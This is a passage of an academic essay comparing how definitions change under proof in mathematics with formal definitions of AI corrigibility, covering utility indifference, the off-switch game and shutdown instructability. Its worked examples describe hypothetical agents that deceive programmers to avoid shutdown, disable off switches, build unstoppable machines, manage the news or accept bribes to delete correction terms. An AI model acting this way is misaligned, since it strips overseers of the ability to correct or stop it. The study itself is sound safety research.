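Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy was the only one she classed as proof-generated. It is defined by sorting the states of a system into a finite number of boxes and recording which box the system is in at each step. The record carries an average amount of information per step, and the entropy is the smallest number that this average never exceeds, however the boxes are chosen. For endless tosses of a fair coin it is 1 bit per step, and for endless rolls of a fair six-sided die it is log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits.

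The definition fits an informal idea of randomness, since a system with positive entropy keeps producing new information. But Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai were also working on the problem of when two systems are essentially the same. Mathematicians call two systems isomorphic if relabelling the states of one, apart from a set of size zero, turns it into the other. A cruder comparison, spectral isomorphism, cannot distinguish any two Bernoulli systems. In the 1950s mathematicians conjectured that some spectrally isomorphic systems are not isomorphic, but couldn't prove it. Isomorphic systems must have equal entropy, so the coin and the die, which have different entropies, are not isomorphic. Kolmogorov settled the conjecture in 1958 with an argument of this kind.

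The informal idea leaves open which set of boxes to use, and the proof explains why the definition takes the largest average over all of them. Measuring the information relative to one natural set would be simpler, but the figure would then depend on the choice of set, and two isomorphic systems could receive different figures. Ornstein later proved the converse for Bernoulli systems, that any two with equal entropy are isomorphic. For example, a fair four-sided die and a loaded five-sided one with probabilities ½, ⅛, ⅛, ⅛ and ⅛ both yield 2 bits per throw, so the two series of throws are isomorphic.

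Werndl's count of proof-generated definitions may be slightly too strict. She allows that a condition justification is also proof-generated when the equivalence is part of a conjecture that somebody wants to establish. Hopf conjectured such an equivalence and replaced strong mixing with weak mixing to get a true one. That looks a good deal like Lakatos's pattern, although she doesn't classify it that way. Even if we count weak mixing as proof-generated, most of the definitions in the table have some other justification. She adds that a similar mix of justifications is normal throughout modern mathematics, but for this she relies mainly on her general knowledge of the subject and a few further examples.

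She also shows how readers can mistake the reason for a definition. Ornstein's other definition of a Bernoulli system requires that the boxes the system visits at different steps be independent, like successive throws, and that the record of boxes determine everything about the system. Some philosophers defended this definition as a direct picture of randomness by appealing to independence alone. Werndl's counterexample is a cube whose points move horizontally in a way that mimics coin tosses but never change height. The boxes are independent, but the system isn't Bernoulli, because the top of the cube never mixes with the bottom. Ornstein needed the second requirement for technical reasons, and Werndl could find no convincing account of it as part of the ordinary idea of randomness.

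### Deconfusion and its critics

The same mistake is a risk in AI alignment, where formal definitions often borrow everyday words. Alignment researchers call clarifying a concept *deconfusion*, a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was early to work on the theory of AI alignment. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, defined it as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

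Soares's example is infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. According to Soares, the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty he understood it without having Georg Cantor's ability, because later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts that he could learn. He thought that words such as "optimization" and "aiming", as people apply them to AI, were still as unclear as infinity was in 1700, and that nobody could safely direct a very powerful system with concepts that vague.

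Soares did not equate deconfusion with proving theorems, but his historical examples are mostly of formalisation. James Clerk Maxwell put into a few equations what Michael Faraday had conveyed in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Soares also lists Cauchy's overhaul of analysis, which is a more awkward example than he may have intended, because it shows that a field can become much less confused and still have a definition that needs to change. Cauchy made analysis far clearer, but his textbook still contained a theorem that fails for Fourier's series on the ordinary number line.

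MIRI's policy at the time made its progress hard to judge. Soares conceded that outsiders had to rely mostly on abstract arguments, with weak support from demonstrations, and said that MIRI would not release the technical details soon. Lakatos's method depends on people looking for counterexamples, which outsiders can't do for work they haven't seen.

In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021), Adam Shimi, who came to alignment from theoretical computer science, warns first against formalising too hastily. A researcher tired of muddy discussion writes down an ad hoc definition and starts proving things about it. The relief of doing mathematics again makes it easy to forget to check whether the definition fits the original concept. Shimi gives his own attempt to define goal-directedness as an example, and credits a colleague, John Wentworth, with pointing out the problem.

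The other trap is to judge a definition by what mathematicians admire, such as elegance, generality or sophisticated machinery. Shimi faults even an elegant model if it leaves out an essential detail of the concept. He suggests imagining that the definition has already failed and looking for where, listing clear positive and negative examples before writing any formulas, and building several toy models that contradict one another. He also recommends starting with one concrete application. A commenter replied that one is only a start, and that a researcher should expect to need at least three, as different as possible, to triangulate the concept.

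Other alignment researchers think Shimi undervalues formal work. One commenter argued to him that a person who really understands a concept should be able to formalise it without much further effort, and that a person who can't may still be confused. The formal version might be useless in itself, but trying to write it tests their understanding, just as writing a program can test whether someone understands an algorithm. Shimi agreed that a completely clear concept should allow a mathematical model, but said a concept can be useful before it reaches that point. He cited ideas such as deception in AI systems, which researchers had discussed productively without an agreed formal definition.

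The remaining disagreement is fairly small. Failure to formalise a concept is some evidence of confusion, but it doesn't make the concept useless. Success is also weaker evidence of clarity than it appears. In the comments on Shimi (2021), *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI offered the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation as a model of deconfusion. Shimi answered that Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, had since questioned some of the theory's assumptions with a new framework, Finite Factored Sets. If so, even one of the field's favourite examples of a finished concept was still open to revision.

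A formal definition can also mislead through its name. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who labelled the main loop of a program "understand". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it had something to do with understanding. Alex Turner, who has become a critic of his own theorems on power-seeking, has applied the warning to alignment. "Reward" in reinforcement learning sounds like something the system wants, but it is a number that the training process uses to adjust the system. Turner is also wary of "power-seeking", "agent" and "optimal". He advises replacing such words, at least privately, with longer phrases for what they literally denote. If a theorem still seems important after that, its appeal probably doesn't come from its vocabulary.

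Researchers also disagree about whether theorems of this kind need experiments. Agent foundations is the branch of alignment research that tries to work out mathematically what agents are and how they behave. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) argued that the field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. It is about something in the real world, so consistency isn't enough. But Altair found it hard to imagine an experiment that would help, because the powerful agents in question did not yet exist and building one to experiment on would be too dangerous. Altair's model was the theory of computation, in which Alan Turing worked out in 1936, without running tests, what a machine can compute.

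An anonymous critic in the comments on Altair's post argued that experiments are how people find out whether a mathematical framework corresponds to anything. Humans and current AI models are both partly agent-like, and current models are easy to test, so the critic saw little reason to trust a theory's claims about future systems if it had no implications for either. The critic suspected that computation was a lucky case and that most informal ideas don't formalise so well. Another commenter, aysja, answered that thought experiments and mathematics had produced many basic concepts in physics and logic, and that most experiments come to nothing too. The critic replied that the physical concepts survived because people later tested them against observations.

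The critic is right that the appeal to Turing assumes what it needs to show, namely that agency resembles computation. Turing found his definition by reflection, but the better reason to trust it is that Alonzo Church and others defined computability in quite different ways, and all the definitions turned out to pick out the same functions. Nothing comparable yet supports the formal definitions of agency. *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science*, a follow-up from November 2025, still treats the nature of the field as unsettled.

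### The four tests

Taken together, these arguments suggest four questions to put to a changed definition.

One test, which comes from Lakatos, is whether a proof or a counterexample forced the change. In the summary of his method that Corfield quotes, the fourth step is lemma-incorporation. A definition with this history differs from one adjusted merely to exclude an embarrassing case, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. But a definition can be worth adopting without such a history. Werndl imagines a computer that produces a definition at random, and the definition happens to capture an important idea. Mathematicians would be right to adopt it.

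The test of need is whether a theorem worth having requires the new definition. It restates Werndl's account of a proof-generated definition as a question. The test has two parts, because a definition may be indispensable to a theorem that isn't worth having. Werndl leaves it to further research to explain in general what makes a conjecture valuable.

One test is whether the new concept turns up in other proofs. Lakatos's fifth step is to examine the proofs of other theorems for the concept, which may lie "at the crossroads of different proofs". Currie's suggestion about interesting concept stretching and Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness also favor reuse. This test is the hardest to pass by accident, since an author can tailor a definition to one theorem but not easily to theorems that other people prove later.

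One test of a changed definition is whether the result still answers the original question. Strawson's objection rests on this test, Carnap's criterion of similarity is a milder form of it, and Shimi's lists of positive and negative examples are a practical way to apply it. Lakatos would not have insisted on it. Zeta, a pupil in *Proofs and Refutations*, says that a critical rationalist is always ready to abandon the original problem for another, and Corfield thinks such changes deserve celebration when made for good reasons. That is reasonable advice for a mathematician, but not for someone who needs to answer a practical question.

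### Applying the tests to uniform convergence

Uniform convergence, the condition that repaired Cauchy's theorem on sums of continuous functions, is about as successful as a changed definition can be, but even its results are mixed.

Seidel's version of the definition easily passes the test of origin. Weierstrass's version, the one that spread, has no visible link to the counterexamples, but mathematicians who learned the definition from him had no reason to think less of it.

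Whether a proof needs a condition is a more complicated question than Lakatos's account suggests. Werndl classes uniform convergence as purely proof-generated, but the proof doesn't use all of it. To show that the sum s is continuous at a point a, it is enough that for every ε > 0 there are a single n and an interval around a on which the remainder |s(x) − sₙ(x)| stays below ε. Uniform convergence requires the remainder to stay below ε for every n beyond some point, and across the whole domain.

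The weaker condition is also necessary. Suppose that the series converges at a and that s is continuous there. Then for some n, sₙ(a) is close to s(a). Both functions are continuous at a, so on some interval around a each stays close to its value at a. The remainder is therefore small on that interval, as the condition requires.

The sequences xⁿ(1 − xⁿ) and xⁿ, both on the interval from 0 to 1, show the difference. Every function in the first sequence is 0 at x = 1, so for any fixed n the remainder is small when x is close enough to 1, and the weaker condition holds without uniform convergence. For xⁿ, the remainder is nearly 1 just below x = 1 for every n, so the condition fails, as it should, because the limit is discontinuous at x = 1.

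Werndl briefly asks how to redefine convergence so that the limit of continuous functions is continuous if and only if the functions converge to it in the new sense. She uses the question to illustrate a definition that would be both condition-justified and proof-generated. One answer is ordinary convergence together with the weaker condition at every point. Mathematicians looked for exact conditions of this sort, and Cesare Arzelà published one in the 1880s. On a strict reading of the need test, such a condition has a better claim than uniform convergence.

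The reuse test reverses this verdict. The functions n·x(1 − x²)ⁿ converge to 0, but the areas under them approach ½. They satisfy the weaker condition at every point because their limit is continuous. So the weaker condition does not guarantee that the areas converge to the area under the limit, whereas uniform convergence does. Analysts had good reason to put the stronger concept in their textbooks, even though their original theorem needed only the weaker condition.

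Uniform convergence also does well on the subject test. Analysts kept the old meaning of "converges", under the name pointwise convergence, and added uniform convergence as a separate concept. A student today can still ask, in the same words as Cauchy, whether a convergent series of continuous functions has a continuous sum. The answer is "not always, but yes if the convergence is uniform".

This assumes that Seidel and Cauchy were talking about the same number line. Currie points out that on the view Lakatos took in 1966, Seidel reinterpreted Cauchy's proof within a rival theory rather than correcting it. In that case the new concept addresses a question Cauchy hadn't asked, and the most admired example of a proof-generated definition fails the subject test. Robinson's more plausible reading avoids this result.

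## The first formal definitions of corrigibility, 2015–2018

Seidel had a theorem and a counterexample before he had a new concept, but research on corrigibility began with a list of requirements. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote the list before anyone had proved anything about a corrigible system. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced their work in October, and they presented it at a workshop the following January.

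### Five conditions on a utility function

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They spell this out in four informal requirements. The agent should

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive them
- repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault
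- preserve their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents

An agent that maximises a utility function usually has a reason to resist both shutdown and changes to that function, and it may deceive its programmers to prevent either. Adding a penalty for deception doesn't solve this, because the agent can still gain by misleading people and so has an incentive to look for ways of doing it that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such a penalty to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil.

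They then reduced the problem to a shutdown button. In their model the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent observes which and acts again. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which is a first attempt at stating their goals and may be wrong. They also have a function U_S that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine these into one function U that meets five conditions:

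1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The list is narrower than the informal idea of corrigibility. It does not require the agent to repair a broken safety measure, and it rules out deception only when the deception affects whether the shutdown button is pressed.

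An agent given the obvious combination of the functions, U_N if the programmers leave the button alone and U_S if they press it, can compare the two cases and steer towards the better one. Suppose finishing its task is worth 100 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by deceiving them, which lowers the value of the finished task by 1. If shutting down is worth 0, deception gives 0.9 × 99 = 89.1, against 50 for honesty. If shutting down is worth 200, the agent does better by alarming the programmers. If this raises the chance of a press to 90% and also lowers the value of the finished task by 1, it gives 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 200 = 189.9, against 150 for doing nothing. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results. The agent has no reason to interfere only when the two cases are worth about the same.

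Armstrong had already proposed a way to keep them equal, called *utility indifference*, and developed it in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), a paper on agents that learn their values. The version in *Corrigibility* leaves U_N unchanged when nobody presses the button. When somebody does, the agent receives U_S plus a correction term that depends on its first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

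Here E is the expected value given the action and whether anyone presses the button. The term f adds what the agent would have expected from carrying on and subtracts what it expects from U_S. If carrying on is worth 100 and shutting down is worth 1, then f = 99, and the agent expects 100 either way.

### What the correction term achieves

Two of the conditions follow easily. The correction term depends only on the first action, so after a press it can't affect the choice of the second. The agent then maximises U_S by shutting down. When the agent chooses its first action, the expected value of U is E[U_N | no press; a] whether or not a press follows. It therefore behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button, and it won't give up any U_N to change the chance of a press.

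This indifference can lead the agent to build machines that ignore shutdown commands. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery obey shutdown commands takes a little extra work, so skipping it raises the expected U_N from 100 to 100.1. If the programmers press the button and the machinery keeps running, U_S is −1,000. The correction term then becomes 100.1 + 1,000 = 1,100.1, so the agent expects 100.1 whether or not the programmers press the button, and it skips the work. Soares and colleagues prove that it does so no matter how small the saving or how large the loss, so the construction fails the condition on building other agents.

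They also found that the agent tries to "manage the news". In their example, U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button then stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the expected U_N given no press is 10. The agent builds the arm, which breaks the condition against causing a press. If someone else has already built an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent removes it, which breaks the condition against preventing a press.

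This second failure doesn't contradict the proof that the agent won't sacrifice U_N to change the chance of a press, because the theorem covers only actions that lower the expected value of U_N when nobody presses the button. Building the arm raises that value from 5 to 10. The authors had warned that some manipulative actions would not fit their formula. In Lakatos's terms, which they don't use, the arm is a global counterexample to the conjecture that utility indifference satisfies all five conditions. The theorem still holds because it uses "manipulative" in a narrower sense than the conjecture does.

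*Corrigibility* (2015) could easily have used monster-barring, by declaring that pressing one's own button after bad luck isn't manipulation. Instead, it kept the conditions and rejected the construction. It suggested that a different kind of conditional reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news, but the failure with the machinery seemed harder to fix. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser before a press will not put any resources into making its machines obey a press. The paper left open how much an agent *should* put into this, since one that preserved its shutdown behaviour above all else might waste enormous resources on checking it. Armstrong's own version of utility indifference avoids the failure with the machinery, but it leads agents to act as if they held false beliefs and so to take bad gambles.

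### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know exactly what that is. A human reaching for the switch is therefore evidence that the robot has made a mistake.

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an act worth U to the human, who knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

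- *Act*: it bypasses the human, for example by disabling the switch, and goes ahead. The result is worth U.
- *Defer*: it tells the human what it plans and waits. The human either lets it proceed, for U, or switches it off, for 0.
- *Switch itself off*: the result is worth 0.

In "The Off-Switch Game", a rational human lets the robot act only when U, the action's value to the human, is at least 0. Deferring to the human is therefore worth U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Acting without deferring is always worth U and switching off is always worth 0, so deferring is on average at least as good as either. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. "The Off-Switch Game" notes that the same reasoning shows why free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off.

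Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Acting gives 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8. Deferring gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0, because the human blocks the act whenever it would do harm. Switching off gives 0. The robot defers, but this is only 0.2 better than acting, because it avoids a harm of 2 that had a probability of 0.1.

Deferring can beat both other options only if the human's choice depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the case where the human presses at random to the indifference results of 2015.

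"The Off-Switch Game" changed what "corrigible" meant. It describes the 2015 paper as calling agents corrigible if they allow themselves to be switched off. Under the theorem's assumptions, its robot has this property and also has no incentive to switch itself off. But the game doesn't model whether the robot builds obedient successors, reports its own faults, or deceives the human about its plan.

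### Humans who make mistakes

The theorem requires the human to be rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues immediately give a case that breaks this assumption, an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's estimate of what it should do is good enough, and the toddler has no idea, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. The case refutes the more attractive claim that uncertain robots let people switch them off, but not the theorem as stated.

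*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for a human who chooses wrongly with some fixed probability. If the human in the example errs a fifth of the time, a robot that defers does the good act with probability 0.9 × 0.8 and the harmful one with probability 0.1 × 0.2, so deferring is worth 7.2 − 0.04 = 7.16. Acting is still worth 8.8, so the robot disables the switch. With an error rate of e, deferring is worth 9 − 9.2e, so the robot defers only if the human errs less than about 2.2% of the time.

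The result depends on how people err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make serious mistakes less often than trivial ones. In their model, the human approves an act of utility U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. At β = 2, the human in the example blocks the good act less than 1% of the time but allows the harmful one about 27% of the time, so deferring is worth about 8.89, slightly more than acting.

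The reply was to put the human's reliability into the theorem. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of deferring is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

where π′ measures how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring pays when the first term is larger, so it takes enough uncertainty and a human whose choices track what is good for them. Wängberg and colleagues extend the analysis to any distribution of beliefs. This is close to lemma-incorporation, because an assumption about the human that had been all-or-nothing becomes a measurable condition of the theorem. The meaning of "corrigible" doesn't change.

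A third paper did change the aim. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the human give a series of orders from which the robot gradually infers what the human wants. They prove that the best possible robot follows every order if and only if the human is rational. With an imperfect human, the robot disobeys more and more as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are right anyway.

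This counterexample again breaks the assumption of a rational human. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should in the long run decide intelligently when to obey, though for now they should err on the side of obedience, and did not try to restore obedience in the model. A car should give control to its owner when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. This goal is sensible, but it gives up the 2015 condition that pressing the button is enough to shut the robot down.

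The off-switch game also assumes that the human's decision is the only evidence the robot will ever get about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In the example, a learning robot that can do this without losing any utility gets 9.0, as much as it gets by deferring to a perfect human and more than by deferring to an imperfect one. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a former site that explained alignment, generalises the objection. An AI system that is uncertain about its goal can resist shutdown now because it expects to learn the goal by watching people. Once it has learned all it can, it will behave like a system whose goal was fixed from the start.

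### Robots with the wrong model

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In it, a human and a robot share a reward that only the human fully knows. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) challenges the assumption that what the robot takes for granted is correct, by considering what happens if a programmer has made a mistake in it.

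In Carey's example a risky act is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. A safe act is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and values the risky act at 2 + 52θ, either 2 or 54. It is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but in both cases it prefers the risky act to the safe act or shutting down, so it ignores any order to do either. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9, so the expected value is negative and the human would be better off without the robot, whatever orders they give.

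Carey then tries the usual fixes. Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown command raises the expected value to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid situations in which a human can give the command. If it can, it will. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down, so the game's expected value is zero. A simple version of utility indifference succeeds if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's utility, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises that utility, for example because the robot can reuse the button's parts. Together, these cases violate each of the four 2015 conditions that concern shutdown.

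Carey's diagnosis resembles Seidel's. The earlier theorems assume that the robot's beliefs are correct given the evidence, which a sign error makes impossible. Carey accepts that the theorems apply to a system with no errors in its reward function or prior beliefs. Requiring this would save the theorems, but Carey argues that it would defeat the purpose of a shutdown button, which people need when other safeguards have failed, so the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

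Soares and colleagues had raised this objection informally in 2015, before the off-switch game existed. Their example was a system built to maximise people's internal satisfaction but uncertain what produces it. The system would have an incentive to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Milli and colleagues had also seen that a wrong model could be dangerous. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some things the human cared about could do worse than one that simply obeyed. They proposed that the robot obey for a trial period and keep obeying if the human's orders in that period didn't fit its model. Carey replied with the example of a robot that can't tell two actions apart. It predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes the trial and then always performs the wrong one of the two actions.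 If the other is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

So Carey proposed a different property. A small module, simple enough to verify, should be able to override the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the system's reward function, prior beliefs or list of actions is wrong. This restores the 2015 requirements and adds that they must hold despite the designers' mistakes. Carey thought such a system could probably be described within CIRL but did not construct one.

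### Christiano's broad sense

While these papers were narrowing the idea, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano widened it. In a June 2017 post also called *Corrigibility*, he used the word in "the broadest possible sense", calling an AI system corrigible if it helps him find out whether he built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed about what the AI is doing, make better decisions and remain in control of his resources, and if it makes sure that all this continues.

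Christiano's preferred design is an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it be corrigible. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer wants it to. It doesn't need to treat the press as new evidence, as in the off-switch game, or have carefully balanced incentives, as in utility indifference. He thought an agent wouldn't need a very accurate model of human preferences to predict that people don't want it to lie to them or ignore an off button.

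He also claimed that corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction". An agent that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly still knows that the overseer wants it to know them better, so it will help to improve itself and build more corrigible successors. If so, designers don't have to get everything exactly right. *The limits of corrigibility* objects that, outside a few simple examples, a strong form of corrigibility requires working out human values, the problem corrigibility was supposed to postpone. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* treats the basin as an abstract description of engineers testing a design, finding faults and fixing them, a process that a non-corrigible agent would have reason to obstruct.

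Christiano did not arrive at the broader meaning through a failed proof. He thought there was about a 50% chance that corrigibility has a clean definition that would matter for analysing AI systems.

### The four tests

The definitions themselves do badly on the test of origin. The 2015 conditions came from intuition, and their authors call them intuitive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues narrowed the word to fit their game, again without a counterexample forcing them to. Counterexamples did produce the assumptions added later of a reliable human, a lack of other evidence and a correct model. In this period the proofs changed the theorems' assumptions much more than the meaning of "corrigible". Carey's demand for robustness to errors is the main exception.

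It is less clear whether a valuable theorem needs the definitions. The off-switch theorem applies a known result about information and would be true without any concept of corrigibility. The 2015 conditions have a better claim to being needed, because that paper's most useful result is that two of them are in tension. Nobody could have shown this while "corrigible" meant only that a system cooperates with correction. The correction term f also has a clear proof-ancestor, since the theorems about rewarding shutdown too little or too much explain why such a term is included.

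Both definitions have been reused. Carey checked examples against the 2015 conditions, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adopts the 2015 paper's informal definition, and Nayebi (2026) restates all five conditions as a formal starting point. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the off-switch game and again finds that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is less rational, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave the switch alone. This reuse is weaker than that of uniform convergence, since most of the later work applies the same list or the same game to the same problem.

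The definitions differ most on the subject test. The 2015 conditions still address the operator's question, but only for the shutdown button. Christiano's sense covers more of what operators want, but it is too loose to refute. The off-switch theorem addresses a different question, about when a robot that already has the right goal gains by asking permission. It excludes the cases that matter to an operator worried that the robot has the wrong goal.

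## Later definitions of corrigibility, 2019–2026

By 2018 researchers had five conditions for a corrigible agent but no design that met them all. The main candidate, utility indifference, did not stop the agent from building machines that did not respond to the shutdown button. Some later researchers tried to repair the design, while others split up the conditions and renamed the parts.

### Holtman's car factory

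Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulates an agent that runs a car factory and can build ten cars per step. Each petrol car earns a reward of 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. The people will press the button after six steps, but the agent can lobby to delay them, building one fewer petrol car for each step it lobbies. If a step of lobbying delays the press by one step, the agent loses 2 in reward and gains 10, because ten cars earn 20 before the press and 10 after it. The agent lobbies whenever lobbying has any effect.

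Like the 2015 correction term, Holtman's compensates the agent, when the button is pressed, for the future reward it expects to lose. With this term, the lobbying disappeared in every simulation, even when one step of lobbying could delay the press by five steps.

Holtman also changed the model of the agent. Soares and colleagues had assumed a utility function that nothing in the world could alter, so their agent had no reason to protect it. Holtman attributes part of their negative result to this assumption. In his simulation the reward function is part of the world, where an accident, an attacker or the agent itself can change it, so the agent has a reason to guard it. Lakatos would have called the assumption of an unalterable utility function a hidden lemma, although Holtman doesn't cite him.

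The simulations also showed that the list of conditions was incomplete. In one run, the factory would lose its ability to build electric cars at step 10 unless the agent gave up one petrol car at step 3. The agent did not, because before the press it plans as though nobody will press the button. People then pressed the button, and the factory built nothing from step 10 on. Holtman therefore added a sixth condition, requiring the agent to maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for minimally successful behaviour after a press. He satisfied it by adding a large penalty for letting them decay.

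The main condition in Holtman's proof is that no action the agent chooses ever changes its reward function. He gives two cases that break it. An "Unstoppable Weasel" chews through the agent's wiring whatever the agent does, and no design could be corrigible in that world. A "Bribal Cat" offers free petrol cars if the agent deletes its correction term. The agent turned down four cars and accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars, but a penalty that high can also make the agent waste resources on unlikely dangers such as meteorites, and makes the agent easier to blackmail.

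Holtman's claim to satisfy the old condition about building other agents is weaker. The rewards after the button press count finished cars, so the agent has no reason to make a second machine stoppable if that machine makes only petrol engines. He assumes that an advanced agent would want control over its machines anyway. He also reports, in a 2020 revision, that an agent can satisfy all six conditions and still be less corrigible than people would like.

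### Outcomes and utility functions

Alex Turner argued in 2021 that some forms of corrigibility cannot be expressed as maximising a utility function. Suppose a robot's utility depends only on what it ends up making, and it always accepts redirection from tea to coffee or from coffee to tea. It must rate coffee at least as highly as tea to accept the first, and tea at least as highly as coffee to accept the second, so it rates them equally. A robot that accepts every redirection must therefore rate all outcomes equally, which leaves it with no goal.

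The argument works only if utility depends on outcomes alone. If utility can also depend on how the outcome came about, the designers can reward "coffee, after somebody asked for coffee". But the robot may then have a reason to provoke the request, the incentive that the 2015 conditions were meant to exclude.

### Carey and Everitt take the word apart

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, thought the field still lacked a clear definition of corrigibility. In their model an AI system acts, a human either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the system then decides what to do. Utility is the human's, and 0 marks a neutral result. They define three properties:

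- *Obedience*: if the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down with certainty, along with any agents it has built. This covers requests that would never have occurred in the ordinary course of events.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the system continue is worse on average than stopping it. The system has to make sure that the human is vigilant.
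- *Caution*: shutting the system down has an expected utility of at least 0.

Carey and Everitt call a system with all three *shutdown instructable* and prove that it benefits the human, or at least does no harm on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the system to stop and it obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore never worse than always stopping, which caution ensures is worth at least 0.

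The proof fails without the caution condition. Suppose a system takes over a town's electricity supply and runs it badly, causing 10 units of harm, but shutting it down would black out the hospital, causing 100. The human is vigilant and rightly doesn't ask it to shut down. The system would obey if asked, but it has made itself indispensable and left the town worse off.

A weaker property, *shutdown alignment*, requires only that the system shut down whenever that would be better for the human, whatever the human requests. Carey and Everitt illustrate it with a chatbot that manipulates its user into requesting the opposite of what is good for them, and then does the opposite of what they request. If the user is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 by continuing to talk, the chatbot continues when they would gain and stops when they would lose, for an average of 0.5. An honest, obedient chatbot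 also averages 0.5. The manipulative chatbot is shutdown aligned, but it disobeys the user and does not try to keep them vigilant.

The two chatbots differ in what happens if the user comes to want something else. Turner proposed this test in 2020 and called it *non-obstruction*. If the user now cares only about having their requests obeyed, the manipulative chatbot is worth −1 to them and switching it off is worth 0. Carey and Everitt prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it passes Turner's test for every change in the human's wishes that leaves the human vigilant. So a system that already knows what its user wants can satisfy those wants and still leave the user without control.

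Carey and Everitt also concede some gaps. A shutdown instructable system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The 2015 requirements ruled out attempts to manipulate, whereas this definition covers only behaviour and its consequences, which makes it easier to test. The definitions of vigilance and caution also refer to the human's true utility. Designers who knew that utility could build a system to maximise it, and would have much less need to request shutdown.

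### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) aims for "shutdownable" agents, which shut down when somebody presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. This is narrower than corrigibility, which he notes also requires an agent to repair the button, accept changes to its design, and keep doing both when it modifies itself.

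His First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Under six conditions, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and try to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which the button is pressed. A sensible agent would meet most of these conditions, such as thinking one step ahead and preferring a higher chance of the outcome it prefers.

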